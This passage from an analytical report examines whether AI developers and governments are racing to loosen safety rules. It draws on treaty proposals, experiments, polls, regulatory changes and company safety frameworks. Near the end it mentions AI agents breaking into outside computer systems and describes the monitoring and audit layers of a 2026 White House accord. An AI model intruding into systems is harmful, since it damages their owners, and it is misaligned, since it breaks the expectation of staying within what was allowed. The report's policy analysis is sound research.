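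Scher and colleagues go much further. Their employer, the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of losing control. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would deny holdouts chips and the equipment to make them, impose sanctions on them and, if they came close to superintelligence, use more forceful disruption.

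Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to follow if the United States and China lead. That is plausible, since few states could build frontier AI without American or Chinese technology. But they acknowledge that neither country is worried enough to start.

Chip controls become less effective as developers learn to build equally capable AI with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a holdout would need only about an eightieth as much after four years. Their proposed treaty therefore also restricts AI research, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

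The threat of withholding chips has less force against China, because the United States already denies it the best ones. Washington could offer to relax these controls in return for restraint, but more chips would also help China train the models that the agreement was meant to limit. The offer would therefore make sense only with close monitoring.

### How strict rules can spread without an agreement

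The theories so far assume that a holdout benefits from having looser rules. David Vogel, an American political scientist, described a case in which the pressure was toward stricter rules. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they wanted to sell there. Once they had paid to develop cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere, and some reason to welcome rules that imposed the same cost on their rivals. Vogel called this the California effect, in contrast to the Delaware effect, in which states loosen company law to attract businesses.

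Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described a Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. Bradford gives five conditions for this effect. The market must be large, and its regulators must be both able to enforce strict rules and willing to make them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to the market's residents. Making a separate version for other markets must be impractical or too expensive. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because their own exporters already follow them and want local competitors to do the same.

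Suppose an AI company earns 100 at home and 40 in a strict foreign market, where complying costs it 15. If it also followed the strict rule at home, it would lose 5 in sales there. Keeping a separate version would cost 10.

| | Same version everywhere | Separate versions | Leave the strict market |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 120 | 115 | 100 |
| A separate version costs only 2 | 120 | 123 | 100 |
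| Complying costs 45 | 90 | 85 | 100 |

The strict rule spreads to other markets only in the top row. In the middle row, the rule protects only the strict market. In the bottom row, the company leaves the strict market, which goes without the product.

A rule about how developers train a model could well spread beyond the countries that adopt it, because training a second frontier model for one market would be very expensive. Rules that require labels on AI-generated images or filters on a chatbot's answers are less likely to spread, because developers can easily switch these features on in one country and off in another. It is still hard to tell whether the EU's AI Act will spread, partly because the EU has postponed many of the Act's requirements.

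The mechanism also works only on companies that want to sell in Europe. An army has no European sales to lose, and neither does a developer that trains a dangerous model outside Europe and uses it only for its own research.

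## Experiments and surveys on racing and regulation

A few researchers have paid people to take part in a race, or asked them which rules they would choose, rather than assuming how they would behave.

### A race for small stakes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online, paired them at random and had each play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, there was a 20% chance after each round that the race would end, so an average race lasted about nine rounds and nobody knew which would be the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

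An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied the race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

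The table works out the points each player could expect from a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who always play Unsafe do much worse than two who always play Safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, and it carries little risk, so both players are tempted. (In the 10% group, Unsafe play was hardly reckless, since it paid slightly better even when both players did it.)

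Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which stops researchers from presenting a pattern they found afterward as one they had predicted. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90% to play Safe more often than players facing 60%. They also expected players with a greater taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to play Unsafe more often. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

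Part of the reason may be that the higher maximum barely reduces the reward for one Unsafe move. But most players took far more risk than a single Unsafe move carries. A winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 34% chance of losing everything in one group and 50% in the other, and this difference seems not to have mattered to players.

The researchers added the 10% group afterwards, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The groups played at different times over about a year, and 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

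The findings that gave the study its title come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their hypotheses had failed. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's move in the previous round. For a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, the chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe one.

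Two simpler analyses of the same data put the odds at about 2.3 and 2.4 times as high. The type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance puts them at only 1.3 times as high, which would raise an even chance to 57%, and this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each extra step behind, but this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The study therefore supports the claim that people copy a rival's risk-taking more strongly than the claim that falling behind makes them reckless. Even so, a rival's risk-taking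 may not cause a player's own, because each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

### Why a setback for one player differs from a disaster for all

In the experiment, a setback ruined only the winner, so a player who feared one could avoid it by losing. Losing the race would not protect a state if its rival lost control of a superintelligence.

This difference could change behaviour in either direction. A developer that bears only part of the harm it might cause has less reason to be careful than these players had, so real racing could be worse. But a player whose rival could ruin them both has a strong reason to encourage the rival's caution, perhaps by holding back first. This incentive produces the hopeful results in some of the theoretical models, but the experiment did not include it.

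The players earned a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes. They were anonymous and had no way to make an agreement, while governments can negotiate, sign treaties and demand inspections. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments, which would bear much more directly on treaties. It would also help to include a group of people developing the technology alone, because every player in this study had a rival and nobody can tell from it whether having one made players act less safely.

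### War games

In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and can negotiate, spy, threaten and attack. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyzed one about AI, Intelligence Rising, based on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions over four years.

According to *The Manhattan Trap*, runners-up in this game's race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The paper quotes the explanation that a state whose rival is about to deploy a transformative AI may see this as a threat to its existence, and "will likely feel justified in launching" attacks if no treaty protects its autonomy. It treats the danger of war as a further reason for every state to hold back.

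The war game is a useful warning because it lets a losing state try to bomb a data centre, an option the simple race models leave out. If players keep choosing it, anyone designing an agreement should consider what the agreement offers the side that is behind.

The game is much weaker evidence about how likely such an attack is. Its designers decide how powerful the winner's AI will be, and a player who expects to be at the winner's mercy has little to lose by attacking. Players also know that nobody will die. An organiser could learn more by running the same crisis many times and randomly choosing which groups start with a treaty or a hotline. If the groups with a treaty fought less often, that would be some evidence that the treaty helped, even if the overall number of wars didn't show how likely war is in reality.

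### Letting people choose between whole packages of rules

Elected governments also have to consider voters. A poll that asks people whether they want AI to be safe won't show what they would give up for it, because nearly everyone will say yes. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to measure these trade-offs, surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

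In a conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical packages whose features vary. Here each package was a proposal for regulating AI that put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Someone might choose between a national, government-run scheme that favours safety and an international, government-run scheme that favours innovation. If they pick the first, researchers can't tell whether they chose it because it favours safety or because it is national. But over thousands of choices between varied packages, the other features largely balance out, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters on its own.

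People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. If they had no preference between the two, they would have chosen each half the time. They also preferred government authority to company authority and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large.

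The averages hide differences that matter for an agreement on frontier AI:

| Country | Safety or innovation | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| Brazil, South Africa | Safety, somewhat less strongly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| China | Leans to safety, but not statistically significant | National |

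Respondents in the two countries whose participation matters most do not share the preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's views also tend to follow their country's competitive position. The Chinese result is a little surprising, since China's government presents the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. Chinese respondents may trust their own regulators more, or may associate international rules with Western ones.

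The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, but not the training of frontier models. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's choices most obviously affect others. It might be stronger for superintelligence too, for the same reason, but the experiment did not test this.

People also responded to the proposals without being told that safety might mean slower growth or a Chinese lead, or which countries would stay out of international rules. The result is good evidence of what people value when everything else is equal, but little evidence of how they would feel if a rival refused the same rules.

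### What Americans tell pollsters

American pollsters have mentioned the rival more often. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) report how much people care about leading in AI. Fox News (2025) asked voters to choose between leading and being cautious. The polling company Change Research asked a similar question, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

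| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important it is for the US to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" | Extremely or very 43%; somewhat 34%; not too or not at all 22% |
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important US world leadership in AI is, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
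| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | The "top priority for U.S. policy on artificial intelligence development" | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" 80%; "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" 19% |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if that potentially gives China the lead (the company's paraphrase) | A majority chose stricter rules |

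RAND overstated its poll result when it summed it up as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win. Its 72% includes everyone who answered above the middle of the scale. The closest match in Pew's poll is the 77% who called leadership at least somewhat important, and fewer than half of Pew's respondents called it very or extremely important.

Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was. American companies have the strongest public models. Some people who say that leadership matters may therefore mean that the United States should catch up. It is hard to guess how they would react to a proposal to give up part of its lead, since they don't know it has one.

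A majority can say they want both leadership and caution because most survey questions don't require people to choose between them. If the same people had answered the Pew and Fox questions, with 77% saying that leadership was at least somewhat important and 80% making careful development the top priority, at least 57% would have said both. Those answers would be consistent, since a person can want leadership and still care more about careful development.

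Even the Fox question, which asks for a top priority, doesn't quite pose a trade-off, because the careful option doesn't mention falling behind. The 80% who chose it may have thought that American companies could take care and still stay ahead. The option also mentions only "effects within the United States", so negotiators can't use the result to gauge support for an international limit.

In the Change Research poll, a majority chose stricter rules even though the question mentioned losing the lead in AI. According to Swartz, even among Republicans more people wanted regulation than opposed it. But the company's public summary gives neither the exact question nor the percentages, so it is hard to judge how serious that loss sounded to respondents. An earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025, found majority support for both stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development.

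A Politico poll from September 2026 is less encouraging for advocates of a slowdown. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split over whether to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. People may expect "stricter rules" to require less sacrifice than slowing down. It's also possible that many people who agree that AI could destroy humanity consider that outcome very unlikely.

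### How much the wording matters

Two polls from September 2026 show how much a question's wording can change the answers. CBS News and YouGov asked what American AI companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55% said they should slow down or stop. A week later, Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should stop or slow the development of "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% said they should do one or the other. The gap is far too large to be sampling error. Quinnipiac's question includes a reason for the pause and a point at which it would end, which also makes it closer to what most advocates of a pause propose.

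*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) presents these two polls alongside three others from 2026, in which between 59% and 71% of respondents said that AI was moving too quickly. One of the three, from January, asked about the use of AI rather than its development. The exact level of worry is therefore uncertain, but a majority expressed it in every poll.

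Republicans were less worried than Democrats in every poll that published results by party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 41% of Republicans. AP-NORC asked a milder question, whether AI is developing too fast, and 54% of Republicans agreed (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Some Republicans evidently think AI is developing too fast but don't want companies to slow down, or at least don't want American companies to slow down alone.

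In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, while slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The parties agreed about human control but differed about competition with other countries. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

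### How dangerous experts think racing is

Experts have also judged the danger of racing itself, in a study by Saeri and colleagues. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

Experts estimated an average 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics (in effect, a safety race) would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new safeguards were introduced. They rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with AI-enabled weapons and with dangerous capabilities in the models themselves. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a loss that a single very destructive hurricane can cause, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of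 the chance that racing destroys humanity.

If governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the experts thought the chance would fall to about 7%. For dangerous capabilities, their estimate fell by a similar amount, but only to 12%. This could mean experts consider racing one of the easier dangers to reduce. Saeri and colleagues warn that it might also reflect the high first estimate, since a larger risk has more room to fall.

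The second estimate also assumes that governments and developers will take those measures, but rivalry is the main reason to expect that they won't. The experts gave these two groups most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks.

The experts specialise in AI risk but have no proven record as forecasters. Many volunteered for the survey, and each rated only risks in their own field, so they may be more worried than other specialists. Every expert also picked the three risks that concerned them most, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. These works also share researchers, so agreement between them is less independent than it looks. Saeri helped to analyse the Intelligence Rising games, and Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, is a listed author of the Delphi study.

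### Why public caution need not become policy

The race experiment and the polls suggest that people's restraint depends on their rivals. Players responded to Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves of their own, and Americans who fear AI are divided over slowing down if it means falling behind. These results fit an assurance game better than a simple love of risk or of winning.

The findings agree less on how people respond to danger. In the conjoint experiment, people who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety, but players who faced a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those who faced 60%. People may be more cautious when they judge a policy than when they compete. If so, polls overstate how carefully the same people would act if they ran a laboratory or a government.

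Even a sincere majority may have little influence if it cares more about other things. AI ranked eighth of ten issues in the December 2025 Fox poll, with 63% of voters very or extremely concerned about it, compared with 90% for inflation and 86% for the price of healthcare. AI has become more prominent since then, and Democrats attacked the Trump administration's resistance to regulation during the 2026 midterm campaign.

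Voters who want caution disagree about who should regulate AI. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 28% most trusted the technology industry to do so, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Leading politicians in both parties have accepted the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China" and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying that "we want to win against China".

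A president may also listen more to supporters than to the whole country. Pew found that 54% of Republicans considered American leadership in AI very or extremely important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Donald Trump's stated reason for rejecting a slowdown, that "whoever wins AI, wins", is closer to Republican voters' views than to the general public's. In the conjoint experiment, well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers, the group many officials come from, put less weight on safety than other people did.

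In China, voters can't remove the national leadership, and outsiders know little about how it weighs public opinion. Public opinion, as measured in the conjoint experiment, gives the leadership no obvious reason to accept international limits, though leaders who wanted limits could probably sign an agreement without much domestic resistance.

None of the American survey questions quoted here covers a limit that China would accept and inspectors could check. A president could justify signing such an agreement by citing the large majorities for human control and independent safety standards, or justify refusing by citing the majority that wants America to lead.

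## Whether governments and companies have loosened their rules to compete

Although most Americans tell pollsters they want caution on AI, the US government has cancelled its main order on AI safety and set out to block state AI laws since January 2025. The European Union has also postponed much of its AI Act. People often call such rollbacks and delays a race to the bottom. A change is good evidence of such a race if a government or company weakened a rule, cited a rival's looser rules as a reason, and had no other motive that better explains the change.

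Governments' stated reasons for loosening rules may not be their real ones. A government may cite competition with China to justify deregulation it wanted anyway, or describe a concession to competitive pressure as simplification. Wanting to lead in AI is also different from loosening a rule because a rival has a looser one.

### What happened with pollution, labour and tax

Economists have studied regulatory competition for decades, and their findings differ by subject. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the research on pollution rules and found little evidence for the common expectation that factories would move in large numbers to countries with weak ones. For most industries, cleaning up cost little compared with wages and materials. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008)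 used better statistical methods and found that American industries facing higher pollution costs did lose ground to imports from Canada and Mexico.

Even if factories move, governments may not loosen their rules in response. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined whether American states enforced pollution law less when competing states did. States did respond to each other, but they followed increases in enforcement as well as decreases, which the theory of a race to the bottom does not predict.

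The evidence of a race to the bottom is stronger for labour standards. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) studied 135 countries over 18 years and found that a country's standards tended to fall when other countries' standards fell. This happened more in enforcement than in law, so anyone who looks only at AI statutes could miss a race to weaken enforcement.

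Corporate tax is the clearest case of governments loosening their rules to compete. The average rate around the world fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25%. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, found that rich countries set their rates partly in response to each other's. A company can move its profits to a low-tax country on paper without moving its factories, so even a small difference in rates is tempting.

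AI resembles both tax and pollution. A developer can train a model anywhere with electricity and chips, but it can't relocate its customers. This suggests that governments will compete more over rules on training than over rules on products. There are too few AI laws to test this statistically, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

### Two American orders

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, according to Defense One (2024). Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI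 Leadership* (2025) that Biden's requirements "would stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership".

Neither document mentions China or any other country's looser rules. The United States was not matching deregulation by China, whose rules were stricter in some ways. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public had needed to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

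Party politics explains the timing better. At a rally in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Republicans complained in their July 2024 platform that the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", according to Fortune (2024). But competition was also part of their case. The Washington Examiner noted that critics thought the order endangered American dominance over rivals like China. Trump would probably have kept his promise whatever China did, though it is harder to say whether he would have made it without the rivalry.

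The December 2025 order against state AI laws explicitly cites competition. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws are "onerous". It also called for a national law that would override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

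The order also argues that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. A strict national law could address the first problem, but the administration asked for a "minimally burdensome" one, so it wanted weaker rules as well as uniform ones.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* offers another explanation, which is that the AI industry pushed hard for federal law to override state law. It also reports that the administration had cleared Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. These chips have roughly six times the processing power of those China could previously buy, and the US government takes 25% of each sale. Selling them would have been a strange choice if fear of a Chinese lead had been the administration's overriding motive, though its officials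 argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

American policy then moved partly the other way. In May 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #170*, Trump dropped a planned order on frontier AI after David Sacks, then his AI adviser, and others intervened. Within about a week, senior officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had revived it, and Trump signed it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the result as a voluntary system in which the government tests frontier models and gets early access to those with advanced hacking abilities. The rivalry with China can hardly have changed much in a week, so the reversal is a good reason to think that American rules depend heavily on which officials the president listens to.

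Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the leading companies in August to settle another voluntary framework. Because the administration keeps the rules private, outsiders can't tell whether it has since made them stricter or looser.

### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for systems built into products such as medical devices now start in August 2028.

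Raposo (2026) reports in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that supporters of the changes to the EU AI Act spoke of "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

Late technical standards are a good alternative explanation for the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that legislators wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties began. Few people would call it a race to the bottom to delay a rule until companies know how to follow it.

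The EU also tightened some rules in the same law. It banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Other parts of the AI Act took effect on schedule in August, according to El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026). These steps show that the EU was not willing to give up every rule to attract AI companies, although a ban on abusive images places very little burden on a frontier developer.

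Late standards and competition probably both contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the duties, and how much each mattered may become clearer in 2027. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. Legislators set fixed dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, late standards could not explain the new delay, and competition would be a more likely cause.

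Britain, by contrast, had no frontier AI law to weaken. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the Labour government has not introduced a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come first, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. Burnham has publicly argued for an international agreement on the basis of AI's dangers and has not mentioned a need to match looser rules elsewhere.

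Competition may still have played a part. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers under Burnham's predecessor had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Other explanations are that such a law is hard to draft, or that Burnham sincerely believes one country's law would achieve little. Researchers who study pollution sometimes distinguish a race to the bottom from regulatory chill, in which governments never adopt a rule because they fear its cost. Britain fits the description of regulatory chill better, which is harder to prove because there is no repeal to examine.

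### Places where rules became stricter

California was the first American state to regulate frontier AI, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. If regulatory competition were strong, it would probably have been among the last. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, days after Trump's order against state laws. In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which adds outside audits. California then became the first state to pass a law on standards for such audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

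These states have been building on each other's laws rather than undercutting them, probably because a developer gains little by leaving California if it still wants Californian customers. It also helps that companies that already publish safety frameworks can comply cheaply.

U.S. state laws would have been stricter without pressure from the industry. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to smaller fines and a text closer to California's law. According to the Center for AI Safety, states vetoed major bills or passed weakened versions in 2025. States may have weakened the bills for fear of losing companies, but ordinary lobbying could also explain the changes.

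South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, even though the country hopes to become a leading AI power. It requires labels on AI-generated content and risk management for the largest models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law is so light that it is only modest evidence against a race to the bottom.

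China has binding rules on chatbots, recommendation algorithms and the labelling of AI-generated content, contrary to the common American claim that Chinese developers face no regulation. But much of this regulation controls what people can read and does little to limit dangerous capabilities. China also softened its chatbot rules before adopting them. A draft of April 2023 made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve that accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Competition is a plausible reason, since Chinese companies were then well behind OpenAI, but legislators often soften drafts after hearing from the people who must follow them.

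If the EU's requirements spread, that would be evidence of a race toward stricter rules. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign, and a year earlier it had withheld some of its models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation.

The resemblance between the European code and American state laws is weak evidence of European influence, because leading developers had begun publishing safety frameworks before either existed. Transformer describes a draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, whose transparency rules resemble those of California and New York, so American legislators seem to be copying California more than the European Union.

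### What became of the Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining when a model's risks would become intolerable. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, which was a stronger promise than any government made at Seoul.

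METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. IBM, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories that still had none, nearly a year after the deadline.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety more broadly. In its winter 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D. The institute is a campaigning group, so it may grade harshly, but its ranking of the companies is informative even if the grades are too low.

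*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, from 2023. On average, they earned just over half the available points. They did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%. The scores depend on what companies disclose, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it, so that figure probably understates their security.

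The leading companies did best in the trackers, and several companies trying to catch up did badly. A simple version of the race account predicts the opposite, that the companies nearest the frontier would skimp most. The results fit the idea that falling behind makes a developer reckless, though the experimental evidence for that idea was weak. The leaders may also have done better because they have more safety staff and get more attention from journalists. IBM and Samsung had no published policy, but they are too far from the frontier for racing to explain that.

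### Promises that depend on rivals

The most direct evidence of a race is in companies' safety policies, some of which allow a company to change its rules in response to a rival's conduct. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

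Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. Relatedly, Google DeepMind's framework states that its safeguards would benefit society much less if other developers did not adopt them.

One reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, withholding a similar model protects nobody from the first one. But each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and does so when it most wants to release its own model. If two companies each wrongly think the other has lowered its standards, both could lower theirs.

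Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. The new policy dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if the company could not make them safe enough in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Of these changes, this one gives the clearest support for the race-to-the-bottom explanation, because Anthropic weakened a precaution and named its rivals' behaviour as a reason. It also gave other reasons, including that nobody could yet measure dangerous abilities precisely enough to say when a model had crossed a threshold. But if measurement had been the only problem, Anthropic could have rewritten the threshold and kept the promise to stop. The new policy also promised more public reporting on risk.

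Four months later, Transformer reports, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic sees itself in an assurance game, where it would hold back if the others did but not alone. One would also expect both from a company that wants credit for caution without having to hold back. Only a real offer of mutual restraint could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

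### The White House agreement

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks companies to set up. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

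Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and he told reporters that companies should police themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders.

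What the auditors check matters as much as whom they report to. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors under the accord are to assess whether controls "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. The Illinois law's audits are similarly limited, because they check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The draft federal bill would go further and have auditors judge whether a company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks.

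The accord also lacks an important part of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. It does not cancel that promise, which five of its six signatories made at Seoul in May 2024 and the sixth, Nvidia, joined later.

The accord adds to what companies have promised, so it is not the loosening that the race account predicts. It might even ease the race a little, because all six companies accepted the same terms and none has to pay for audits that the others avoid. But it may also have replaced something stricter. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. Trump's motives probably included the midterm elections, then five weeks away, as well as competition with China. After the meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic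 said that everyone needed to work together "to make sure we can win" the race "and win safely".

### Which changes fit

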